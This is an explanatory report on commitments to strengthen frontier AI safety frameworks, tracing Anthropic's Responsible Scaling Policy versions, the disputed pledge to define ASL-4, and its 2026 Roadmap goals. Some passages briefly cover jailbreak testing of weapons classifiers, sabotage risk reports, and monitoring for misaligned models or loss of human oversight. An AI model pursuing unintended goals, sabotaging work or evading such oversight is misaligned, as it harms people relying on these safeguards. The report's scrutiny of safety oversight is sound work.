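# Commitments to strengthen frontier AI safety frameworks on a schedule or ahead of capability

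## What does it mean to promise a stronger safety framework in advance?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will look for and limit the models' most severe risks, those on the scale of help with a biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI calls its policy a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic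 a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a certain level of dangerous ability, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. These can include filters against misuse, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

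One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For models that can do this, Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. It also vets the trusted users it exempts from the classifiers, continually searches for ways around them, and applies security controls. OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

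Developers test a model to know when it is getting close to a level of ability that worries them. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set its tests to trigger somewhat below that level, so that a pass would warn the company while there was still time to act. This kind of test is called a warning-sign evaluation.

Anthropic grouped its thresholds and safeguards into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the Claude models of 2023, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Until October 2024, the term "ASL" could describe both models and protections, but since then it has described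 only protections.

Frameworks are voluntary unless a law requires them, and Anthropic describes its RSP as voluntary in the opening line. California's Senate Bill 53, however, obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and those who sign must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic deals with its statutory obligations in separate documents, so a promise in the RSP is not necessarily a legal duty.

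### Why a framework has to grow

In 2023, Anthropic's higher AI Safety Levels were for systems that nobody had built, whereas biosafety levels deal with existing organisms. Anthropic thought that measures written for every future level at once "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It likened its approach to "building the airplane while flying it", defining two levels and promising to define the rest as it went along.

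Waiting until a dangerous model appears to plan safeguards is no better, because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 measures alone to need substantial investment and planning, and thought the levels above might depend on research breakthroughs. Models can also become dangerous before the safeguards are ready. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, Anthropic (2026) gave itself until July 2027 to make most of a long list of security improvements. The same document called it plausible that Anthropic's models could automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. Older industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not have that option, since some possible harms are irreversible.

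A more practical reason for such a promise is that safety work of this kind needs many departments to cooperate and competes with products that bring in money. Anthropic hopes a public goal will act as a "forcing function", a deadline that makes everyone give the work higher priority, and it credits its earlier policy with doing this for the ASL-3 protections.

### Three promises that are easy to confuse

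A developer may promise to apply a safeguard that it has already described, once a model crosses the matching threshold. OpenAI's rule about models at the High threshold is one example. Keeping such a promise can take a great deal of engineering and may protect the public much better, but it doesn't change the framework.

A developer may promise not to weaken its protections. In its current policy, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. Although this wording mentions improvement, Anthropic can keep the promise by leaving the protections unchanged.

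This section covers a different promise, which is to extend or strengthen the framework, or the safeguards under it, by a date, after an event, or before a capability arrives. We call this a "progression duty."

Some clauses are hard to classify. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed all twelve frameworks for the research group SaferAI, found that developers tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Such a clause is a progression duty, usually a vague one, because it promises to define the safeguard later, even though it is worded like an ordinary pairing of threshold and safeguard.

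### The forms a progression duty takes

The best-known example is Anthropic's 2023 pledge to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and to do the same for each later level. If the company kept this pledge, it would always have rules for the level above that of its newest model.

Promises to review are more common. METR found that all twelve frameworks have some provision for updates. Some reviews happen at regular intervals. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report assessing its models' risks and its protections, and must go over any changes to its safeguards and any safety goals it missed. Others follow an event. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades to a new set of safeguards, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

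Dated goals are more specific about the result. One goal in Anthropic's May 2026 Roadmap was to establish central records of all critical AI development work inside the company by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for signs of theft, sabotage or other worrying behaviour. It is debatable whether goals like this are duties, since Anthropic states in its policy that they "are not hard commitments". The policy does require the company to keep a Roadmap and report on whether it meets the goals.

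Finally, a developer can tie its own progress to that of its rivals. Under its "general upleveling" commitment, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match or beat a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and it could do the same at comparable or lower cost. It does not promise to delay any model in the meantime. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the clause as support for a "race to the top" and would like other companies to copy it. Several developers also measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across all of them. The upleveling clause avoids this problem because a competitor's weaker safeguard does not trigger it.

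### The parts of a duty

A progression duty can be described by who owes it, what triggers it, what they must produce, how good the product must be, and who may change the terms. All five are fairly clear for a goal that Anthropic set in February 2026, now archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic owed the duty, and the trigger was a date, 1 January 2027. It had to produce an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to misbehave despite its safeguards, in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the combined efforts of all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, and Anthropic had to write a report comparing the two. Anthropic could revise the goal by itself. It reported that it had completed the work on 6 October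 2026, almost three months early.

Few duties are as definite as that, and each part can go soft in its own way.

A company can have a duty without making any particular person in it accountable for that duty. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. This is unusual. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on whether they provide for a dedicated executive in charge of risk, the median score was zero.

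The main issue with triggers is who decides that they have been met. Anyone can tell when a date has passed, but it is harder to tell when a model has reached a given capability. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a fairly clear trigger. It committed to adding a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy once its models passed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming skill. More often, the developer judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it may prefer not to find out. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have required very costly work or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

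A promise to strengthen a safety framework may produce a document or a working protection, and a reader can easily confuse the two. The jailbreak goal called for a working system. The 2023 pledge called for definitions and tests, so Anthropic could have met its exact terms without building any new safeguards. The October 2026 Roadmap also includes a goal to produce a document, a policy framework on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes this framework as a complement to policies on releasing dangerous models. A developer can hardly build to a standard that nobody has written, but a written standard does not by itself prevent theft.

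A developer can fail to meet a quality standard such as "at least as good as the bug bounty," but a promise of "a significant effort" is much harder to break because the developer decides whether its own effort was significant.

The power to change the terms is probably the most important part of such a promise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board but cannot veto the changes. The terms for the Roadmap are looser: Anthropic may revise its goals, though it "will strive to avoid" lowering them merely because it cannot meet them. In both cases Anthropic can rewrite its own commitments, which is normal for a voluntary policy but would be odd in a contract. Publicity is the main check on this power. Anthropic logs its changes,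 but Stelling and colleagues point out that when a developer does not, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

### Reviewing is not strengthening

Suppose a fictional company, Northfield AI, includes a common type of statement in its framework: "We will review this framework every year."

In the first year, two Northfield managers spend an afternoon reading the framework, agree that it is still adequate, and record that conclusion. In the second year, they correct the names of some models and update the date. In the third year, they delete a test that the engineers find slow. Meanwhile, Northfield's models go from writing short scripts to running research projects unaided. The company has kept its promise every year, but its framework is weaker than when it started.

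Northfield's commitment specifies an owner and a date, but it doesn't require the reviews to produce anything, set a standard for them, or limit what the managers may remove. Nobody at Northfield has acted in bad faith, and the reviews had some value, since a review can find a real gap or correctly conclude that nothing needs to change. An outside audit might not fix the commitment's weaknesses. Anthropic, for instance, commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the check expressly excludes "substantive outcomes". An auditor with the same brief at Northfield would confirm that the reviews took place.

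Northfield could instead have written: "By 1 March each year we will publish a new version that adds at least one capability threshold our current models cannot reach, the safeguards it will require, and the date by which we expect them to be working. We will list anything we have removed and explain why. Only the board may postpone publication, and it must announce the postponement before the deadline." A lazy company could still choose a trivial threshold or promise weak safeguards. But it could no longer meet the commitment by spending an afternoon reading the framework and filing a note, and anyone could check whether a new version had appeared by 1 March.

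## Did Anthropic define the next safety level before reaching the current one?

Anthropic did so only in part. In March 2025, it published capability thresholds above those for ASL-3, and 52 days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to run under ASL-3 protections. But in the same March update, it withdrew its pledge to define the next level in advance, which had also promised tests for that level, and it never wrote the ASL-4 safeguards into its policy. Whether Anthropic broke its word depends largely on which wording of the pledge is used.

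### What Anthropic promised to define

Anthropic stated the pledge several times in version 1.0 of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, and once in the post announcing the policy. The wordings are similar but not identical.

| Where the wording appears | What Anthropic would define | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, opening description of the scheme | "ASL-4" | By the time it reached ASL-3 |
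| Policy, list of initial commitments | ASL-4 evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models |
| Policy, chapter on ASL-3 | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models |
| Announcement | ASL-4 measures | Before it reached ASL-3 |

In the detailed clauses, Anthropic promised to describe what an ASL-4 model could do and how it would detect that one was approaching, but not how it would protect such a model. Anthropic went further in the announcement, writing that its ASL-4 measures did not exist yet and that "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". Someone who read only the announcement would therefore have expected finished safeguards.

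Version 1.0 gives some support to that broader reading. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that a term like "ASL-4" referred mainly to a set of safety measures, and only colloquially to a model that needed them, so defining ASL-4 would mean defining the measures. Anthropic also wrote that the scheme would ensure it always had guardrails for its next model, which a threshold without safeguards would barely provide.

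Still, a detailed clause normally counts for more than a summary of it, and Anthropic had practical reasons to promise only thresholds and tests. It expected its ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two, but thought ASL-4 security would probably take new research and several years of planning. It did sketch the ASL-4 safeguards, though it called the sketch a guess. Stealing the model would be prohibitively costly even for a state with help from many employees and the model itself, software would monitor all use for attempts to cause harm, and outside auditors would check the protections. The narrower reading fits the policy better, though it was understandable for people to take the announcement at face value.

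Under the narrower reading, the safeguards still had a deadline. Under version 1.0, if a model came close to a new level, Anthropic had to stop training until it had defined that level, updated the policy and put the security measures in place. So the ASL-4 tests were due as a model approached ASL-3, and the ASL-4 security measures were due as a model approached ASL-4. The tests had to come first because without them Anthropic could not tell when a model was close enough to ASL-4 that training had to stop.

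Version 1.0's own ASL-3 tests for autonomy are a good example of how detailed those tests would have had to be. Anthropic listed five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as adding an administration page to a popular open-source web framework, or retraining a small language model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, on a budget of about $1,000 a try, and passing half the tasks was the warning sign. The tasks were placeholders that Anthropic expected to replace, but they were specific enough for an outsider to know what would count as a warning.

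Anthropic's ASL-3 tests for biological weapons were much less developed. It described how it would design them, starting from the most likely kinds of attack and working towards measurable signs of the abilities an attacker would need. But it did not publish any tests, and it planned to share only what was useful and safe to share. If it had kept the pledge exactly as written for ASL-4, the public might have seen full tests for autonomy but only an outline of the tests for weapons.

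### When the pledge fell due

The deadline was "before we first train ASL-3 models", which Anthropic explained in brackets as before continuing to train past the point where the ASL-3 tests were triggered. The deadline therefore depended on when the tests were first triggered during development, not on when a model was released. Working out when that would happen requires the concept of effective compute.

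Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Raw compute understates developers' progress because they also improve their methods, so the same compute yields a more capable model each year. Effective compute corrects for this by counting roughly the compute a model would have needed if the methods had stayed the same. If a developer doubles its compute and also finds a method that makes each unit twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so Anthropic proposed to infer it from the model's performance, for instance from how well it predicts text it has not seen before.

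Version 1.0 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would cross the real ASL-3 threshold at 60 units of effective compute. The tests should then be triggered at 10 units. Anthropic tests a model at 4 units and finds nothing. The next test is due at 16 units, and this time the model triggers it. Training has to pause, and Anthropic must finish the ASL-3 security measures if they are not ready. The pledge also requires the company to have its ASL-4 thresholds and tests before it trains past 16 units, even though the model is still well short of 60.

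The worst case is a model that only just avoids the warning. If Anthropic tests it at 9.9 units, just below the trigger, the next test comes at 39.6 units, so training continues to almost four times the warning point before anyone finds out. That still leaves some room, since 60 is about 1.5 times 39.6. The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval to guarantee this room. With a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval, the margin never falls below 1.5 times.

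Anthropic also had to repeat the tests every three months, because people find better prompts and tools for a model after its main training ends. A model that stayed at 4 units could trigger a test in the spring that it had not triggered in the winter, and Anthropic would then have to fulfill its pledge even though nobody had used any more compute on training.

Anthropic had some control over the deadline. If it concluded that a test had been triggered much too early, it could write a new one, update the policy and continue training.

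### Version 2.0: the thresholds stay and the tests go

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of the policy with version 2.0, in which it promised to add the capability thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards. It was already working on these thresholds, but warned that they might not cover every risk because it would prioritize the capabilities likely to emerge first. Anthropic said it would assess any model past an ASL-3 threshold against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it.

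Anthropic could not make that assessment without first writing the thresholds, so this half of the pledge remained, but the deadline changed. The thresholds were due under version 1.0 when a warning sign first appeared in training, and under version 2.0 before Anthropic either deployed a model that had crossed the ASL-3 threshold or trained further models above it.

Anthropic dropped its promise to specify tests in advance and would no longer rely on such tests for any level. Instead, for each significantly more capable model, it would make a written case that the model was far enough from every threshold. The case would cover the likely threats, the results of whatever tests Anthropic judged best at the time, evidence that it had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, and a rough forecast of how much further training might add. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss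 new risks or be triggered too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Tests of AI models do go out of date quickly, and in 2023 Anthropic was already almost certain that its autonomy tasks would need substantial changes. But a developer that chooses its tests after building the model has more freedom to pick ones that produce convenient results, even unintentionally. The pledge would have removed some of that freedom.

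In its changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic described the general change to testing but did not mention its pledge to define the next safety level before reaching the current one. Readers had to work out that the ASL-4 tests had been removed.

Version 2.0 also included a smaller commitment to develop the policy as models improved. Once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would specify the safeguards for models that automate AI research and update its list of thresholds to consider further risks. Five months later, in version 2.1, Anthropic described those safeguards in more detail and removed the promise to update the list when a model reached that level.

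### Three days late

When Anthropic released version 2.0, it also published an account of where it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had missed one deadline, finishing its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. According to Anthropic, its staff used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, which improved the tests. The new policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

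Anthropic missed the deadline by only three days, and few outsiders would have known if it had said nothing. But it then doubled the time allowed, which made the deadline easier to meet and shows how a company can relax a voluntary commitment it finds inconvenient. Its reason may well be right, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and it kept the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute requires new tests whatever the date.

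More importantly for the pledge, Anthropic admitted in the same account that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on past observations and rough predictions. In the example above, the tests go off at 10 units because the danger threshold is at 60. If the true buffer were threefold, the threshold would be at 30 units, and a test at 39.6 would come too late to stop the model from crossing it or to make Anthropic define the next level first.

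Some tests had also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker than it is, which again delays the warning. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. In version 2.0 it dropped the sixfold figure because it considered the science of testing too immature to support a precise one.

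### Version 2.1: Anthropic withdraws the pledge

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. As promised the previous October, Anthropic used it to define thresholds beyond the one that Claude Opus 4 would soon approach. It labelled them by domain and number. CBRN-3 was the existing threshold of giving people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

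A model would reach CBRN-4, a new threshold, if it could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

The other two came from splitting an existing threshold for AI research and development. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. AI R&D-5 was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute behind leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold and improvements after training another threefold. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year. A model would meet the AI R&D-5 threshold if two years of such progress happened in one, which is 35 times 35, or a little over 1,200-fold. Anthropic rounded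 this to 1,000.

The thresholds were fairly specific. The safeguards attached to them were less so.

| Threshold | Safeguards in version 2.1 | How far Anthropic had described them |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | A list of criteria for each standard |
| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 deployment and security standards (expected) | Left to a future update |
| AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 security standard, plus a written case about misalignment | Criteria for the security; an outline of the case |
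| AI R&D-5 | At least the ASL-4 security standard, probably with a similar written case | One aim for the security: to prevent theft by states |

The written case for AI R&D-4 had to identify the main risks from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. Despite the "4" in its name, AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic would already have in place if it had prepared for CBRN-3.

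In the changelog at the end of the same document, Anthropic said it would no longer promise to have "ASL-N+1 evaluations" ready before it had built ASL-N models. This ended the pledge for ASL-4 and every level after it. Anthropic said the pledge would add needless complexity because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It thought it more sensible to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

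The table above supports Anthropic's point about levels. Under the 2023 scheme, a model moved from ASL-3 to ASL-4 as a whole. By 2025, a model could be close to a higher threshold in AI research but far from one in biology, and the two areas might need different safeguards. The company would therefore not have "reached" a level at any single moment.

But this is a better reason for rewording the pledge than for dropping it. Anthropic could have promised to define the next threshold and its tests in each domain before a model crossed that domain's current threshold, which would not have required the levels to line up. The real obstacle was probably that by October 2024 Anthropic had stopped specifying tests in advance altogether.

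The announcement was also easy to miss. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 mentioned the new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds but not the pledge it replaced. Anthropic disclosed the pledge's removal only on the last page of the full policy.

In version 2.1, Anthropic still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. This resembles the backstop in version 1.0. Anthropic could therefore release any number of models under ASL-3 without describing ASL-4, as long as none of them reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5.

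### Claude Opus 4 and the dispute

Anthropic changed the policy once more before the release, with version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under the control of a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. It did not change the thresholds, and still said the ASL-4 safeguards would come "in a future update".

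Eight days later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The same day, the AI industry newsletter Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The article reported that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 although its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4, and that the company had therefore abandoned one of its earliest promises.

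An Anthropic spokesperson first told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete included this reply and responded that the original pledge had also covered warning-sign evaluations, and that the current policy contained no detailed ones.

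The cruder accusation that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 at all also spread online. Anthropic staff called this false, saying that CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 were the ASL-4 thresholds and that the company had tested Opus 4 against both before releasing it. One critic, who had remembered the pledge as being about thresholds, apologised for repeating the claim. Others then asked where Anthropic had described the ASL-4 standard itself, and pointed out that AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security.

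Most of the disagreement goes away once "define ASL-4" is broken into its parts.

Anthropic was right about the thresholds, since it had published CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, which both led to ASL-4 safeguards, before it released Opus 4. It is harder to tell whether it met the original deadline. Version 1.0 required the thresholds before training continued past the first ASL-3 warning sign, and Anthropic's policy documents do not give a date for any such sign in the training of Opus 4. Obsolete understated the pledge by describing it as a promise not to release an ASL-3 model before defining ASL-4, when the 2023 text set an earlier and stricter limit.

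Obsolete was right about the tests. Anthropic had pledged to define tests for the higher thresholds before a model reached the ASL-3 warning signs, but neither version 2.1 nor version 2.2 contains any. Anthropic must have had some by May 2025, since it used them to conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections. But tests that a company chooses while assessing a finished model do not commit it to anything beforehand, even if they are good tests.

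Anthropic had not written the safeguards. The pledge required them as Anthropic described it in its own announcement, but not on the narrower reading.

Anthropic might also have argued that it had not reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that the company called the protections for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional" because it had neither established nor ruled out that the model needed them. This defence would be weak under the 2023 text, because the pledge fell due at the first warning sign, before the threshold itself. A model that Anthropic could no longer show to be safe under ASL-2 would very probably have set off the tests for those signs. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons.

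Under the policy in force on the day of the release, Anthropic had no duty to define ASL-4 tests. It had changed the policy by the proper procedure and noted the change in the changelog. When Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if the company could revise it, the spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not just revise its policy whenever it wanted, because every change needs the board's approval. Obsolete later added to its article that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a document linked from its website.

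The most accurate description is that Anthropic withdrew the pledge shortly before it would have mattered. For someone who had relied on it in 2023, the practical result was much the same as a breach, because the first ASL-3 model arrived without the promised tests for the next level. Version 1.0 of the policy, published in 2023, had allowed for revisions, but Anthropic expected most of them to be incremental, "for example adding a new ASL level", and reserved any substantial loosening for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on course to cause a global catastrophe.

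### Did Anthropic reconsider its thresholds?

The new duty applied almost immediately, because the release of Opus 4 was the first upgrade to a new set of safeguards. The duty is worded more strongly in the body of version 2.1 than in the changelog. While upgrading a model's safeguards, Anthropic would "update this policy to include any additional Capability Thresholds" for which the new safeguards would not be enough, and would check that the model was well short of those thresholds.

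Anthropic says it made the check when it ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections. There is less evidence that it made the update. Its log of policy changes has no new version between 14 May 2025 and 24 February 2026, so it added no thresholds for nine months after the upgrade.

This does not prove that Anthropic neglected the duty. It had to add thresholds only if it found that some were missing, and it had reviewed the list less than two months before the release. It may have counted that review as the reconsideration, or it may have looked again in May and found nothing to add. The log has no entry for either. Readers could have checked the old pledge by looking for the tests in the policy, but a company can keep a promise to reconsider without leaving any record.

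A reconsideration might have filled some gaps. Since October 2024, Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a danger it was still investigating. It aimed to set a threshold and safeguards for them in a later version, but version 2.2 still had neither.

One of the existing thresholds was also becoming difficult to use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had already responded to this problem when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The promise strengthened its safeguards against misaligned models, since the reports supplied much of the argument that AI R&D-4 would have required, without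 Anthropic first having to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold. It was a separate commitment and did not change the policy.

### Version 3.0: no more lists for future levels

Two weeks after that report, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It had still not published the ASL-4 standards it had put off to "a future update" in version 2.1, and it no longer planned to.

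In an appendix to the current policy, Anthropic explains that it now uses AI Safety Levels only for protections it already has in place. It found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for more capable future models, and prefers to set out what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover. This extends a change Anthropic began in 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a written case for each model. Because Anthropic no longer defines future levels, a pledge to define the next one makes little sense.

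Anthropic's second reason for the rewrite concerns its competitors. In earlier versions, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

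*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, appeared on the day of the rewrite and predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although it was easy to get the impression that the company could not back out of its commitments. Anthropic could indeed always revise the policy, but the warning about competitors does not explain why it dropped the next-level pledge in 2025. It did so for the sake of simplicity and did not mention competitors as a reason.

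The change is clearest for the most dangerous weapons. In 2025, Anthropic expected a model at the CBRN-4 threshold to require ASL-4 protections for both deployment and security. The closest threshold in the current policy covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic now plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. The policy lists stronger security, roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, among its recommendations for the industry.

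## Has Anthropic met the dated goals it set in 2026?

By its own account, Anthropic has so far met four of the eight goals it set on 19 February 2026, five days before version 3.0 of its policy took effect. It retired a fifth goal, on Claude's values and behaviour, 18 days after the deadline with part of the work unfinished. The other three are due in 2027, which may be too late, because Anthropic stated on 10 November 2026 that it had met the capability threshold by which it had expected to finish most of the goals.

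### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must keep a list of "ambitious but achievable" goals, report whether it achieves them, and set new ones when it does. It publishes a redacted version of the roadmap and gives the full version to its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and every full-time employee. The goals are not binding, so Anthropic could miss all of them and still comply with its policy if it reported that it had missed them.

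Anthropic has promised to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot meet it. This promise is weak because it only requires the company to try, and it doesn't cover goals lowered for other reasons. A company that falls behind on a project can usually name a better use for the same engineers. Anthropic gave a reason of that kind the one time it postponed a deadline.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also account for missed goals and changes to the Roadmap. But it decides what counts as a miss, and it has not marked any goal in its archive as missed. It has called goals "completed" or "retired", and wrote that it considers one goal fulfilled. It published its latest Risk Report in August 2026, before it retired the goal about Claude's behaviour. The next report is due by February 2027 and should be the first to cover that decision.

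Since version 3.2 of the policy (April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any section of a Risk Report. The reviewers would see almost everything that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

Williams and Freund think the Roadmap and Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent, but point out that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow. They think whether the new policy does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react, and they worry that others will treat it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

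Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February but has left the wording of the Roadmap section unchanged. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It was apparently still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on Anthropic's policy page more recent than the August Risk Report. Anthropic may revise the policy again. On 2 November, it told investors that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering changing the policy to preserve human control, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

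### The record, goal by goal

The table below combines Anthropic's current Roadmap with its *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of goals the company has completed or significantly changed. An arrow marks a goal that followed from the one above it.

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Outcome | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Done, according to an update of 2 April | Anthropic |
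| → Mock secure research environment, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | Mostly done, without the physical security | Anthropic |
| → Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Done | Anthropic |
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Done on 29 March | Anthropic |
| → New data retention goal, or notice that there would be none | 11 May 2026 | None | Notice given on 5 May | Anthropic |
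| Policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Counted as done on 8 July | Anthropic |
| → Proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | – |
| → Framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, partly unfinished | Anthropic |
| In-house jailbreak finding that matches the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Done on 6 October 2026 | Anthropic |
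| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Central, AI-monitored records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Open | – |

Anthropic has moved only one of these thirteen deadlines. It posted no further update between 19 October and 24 November 2026.

### The jailbreak goal

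Anthropic's clearest success is its in-house method for finding jailbreaks. In February, it was only moderately confident that it could match the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, because progress on this research problem was hard to predict.

Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired eight questions from the bounties with three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 pairings. The system's result beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied it in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

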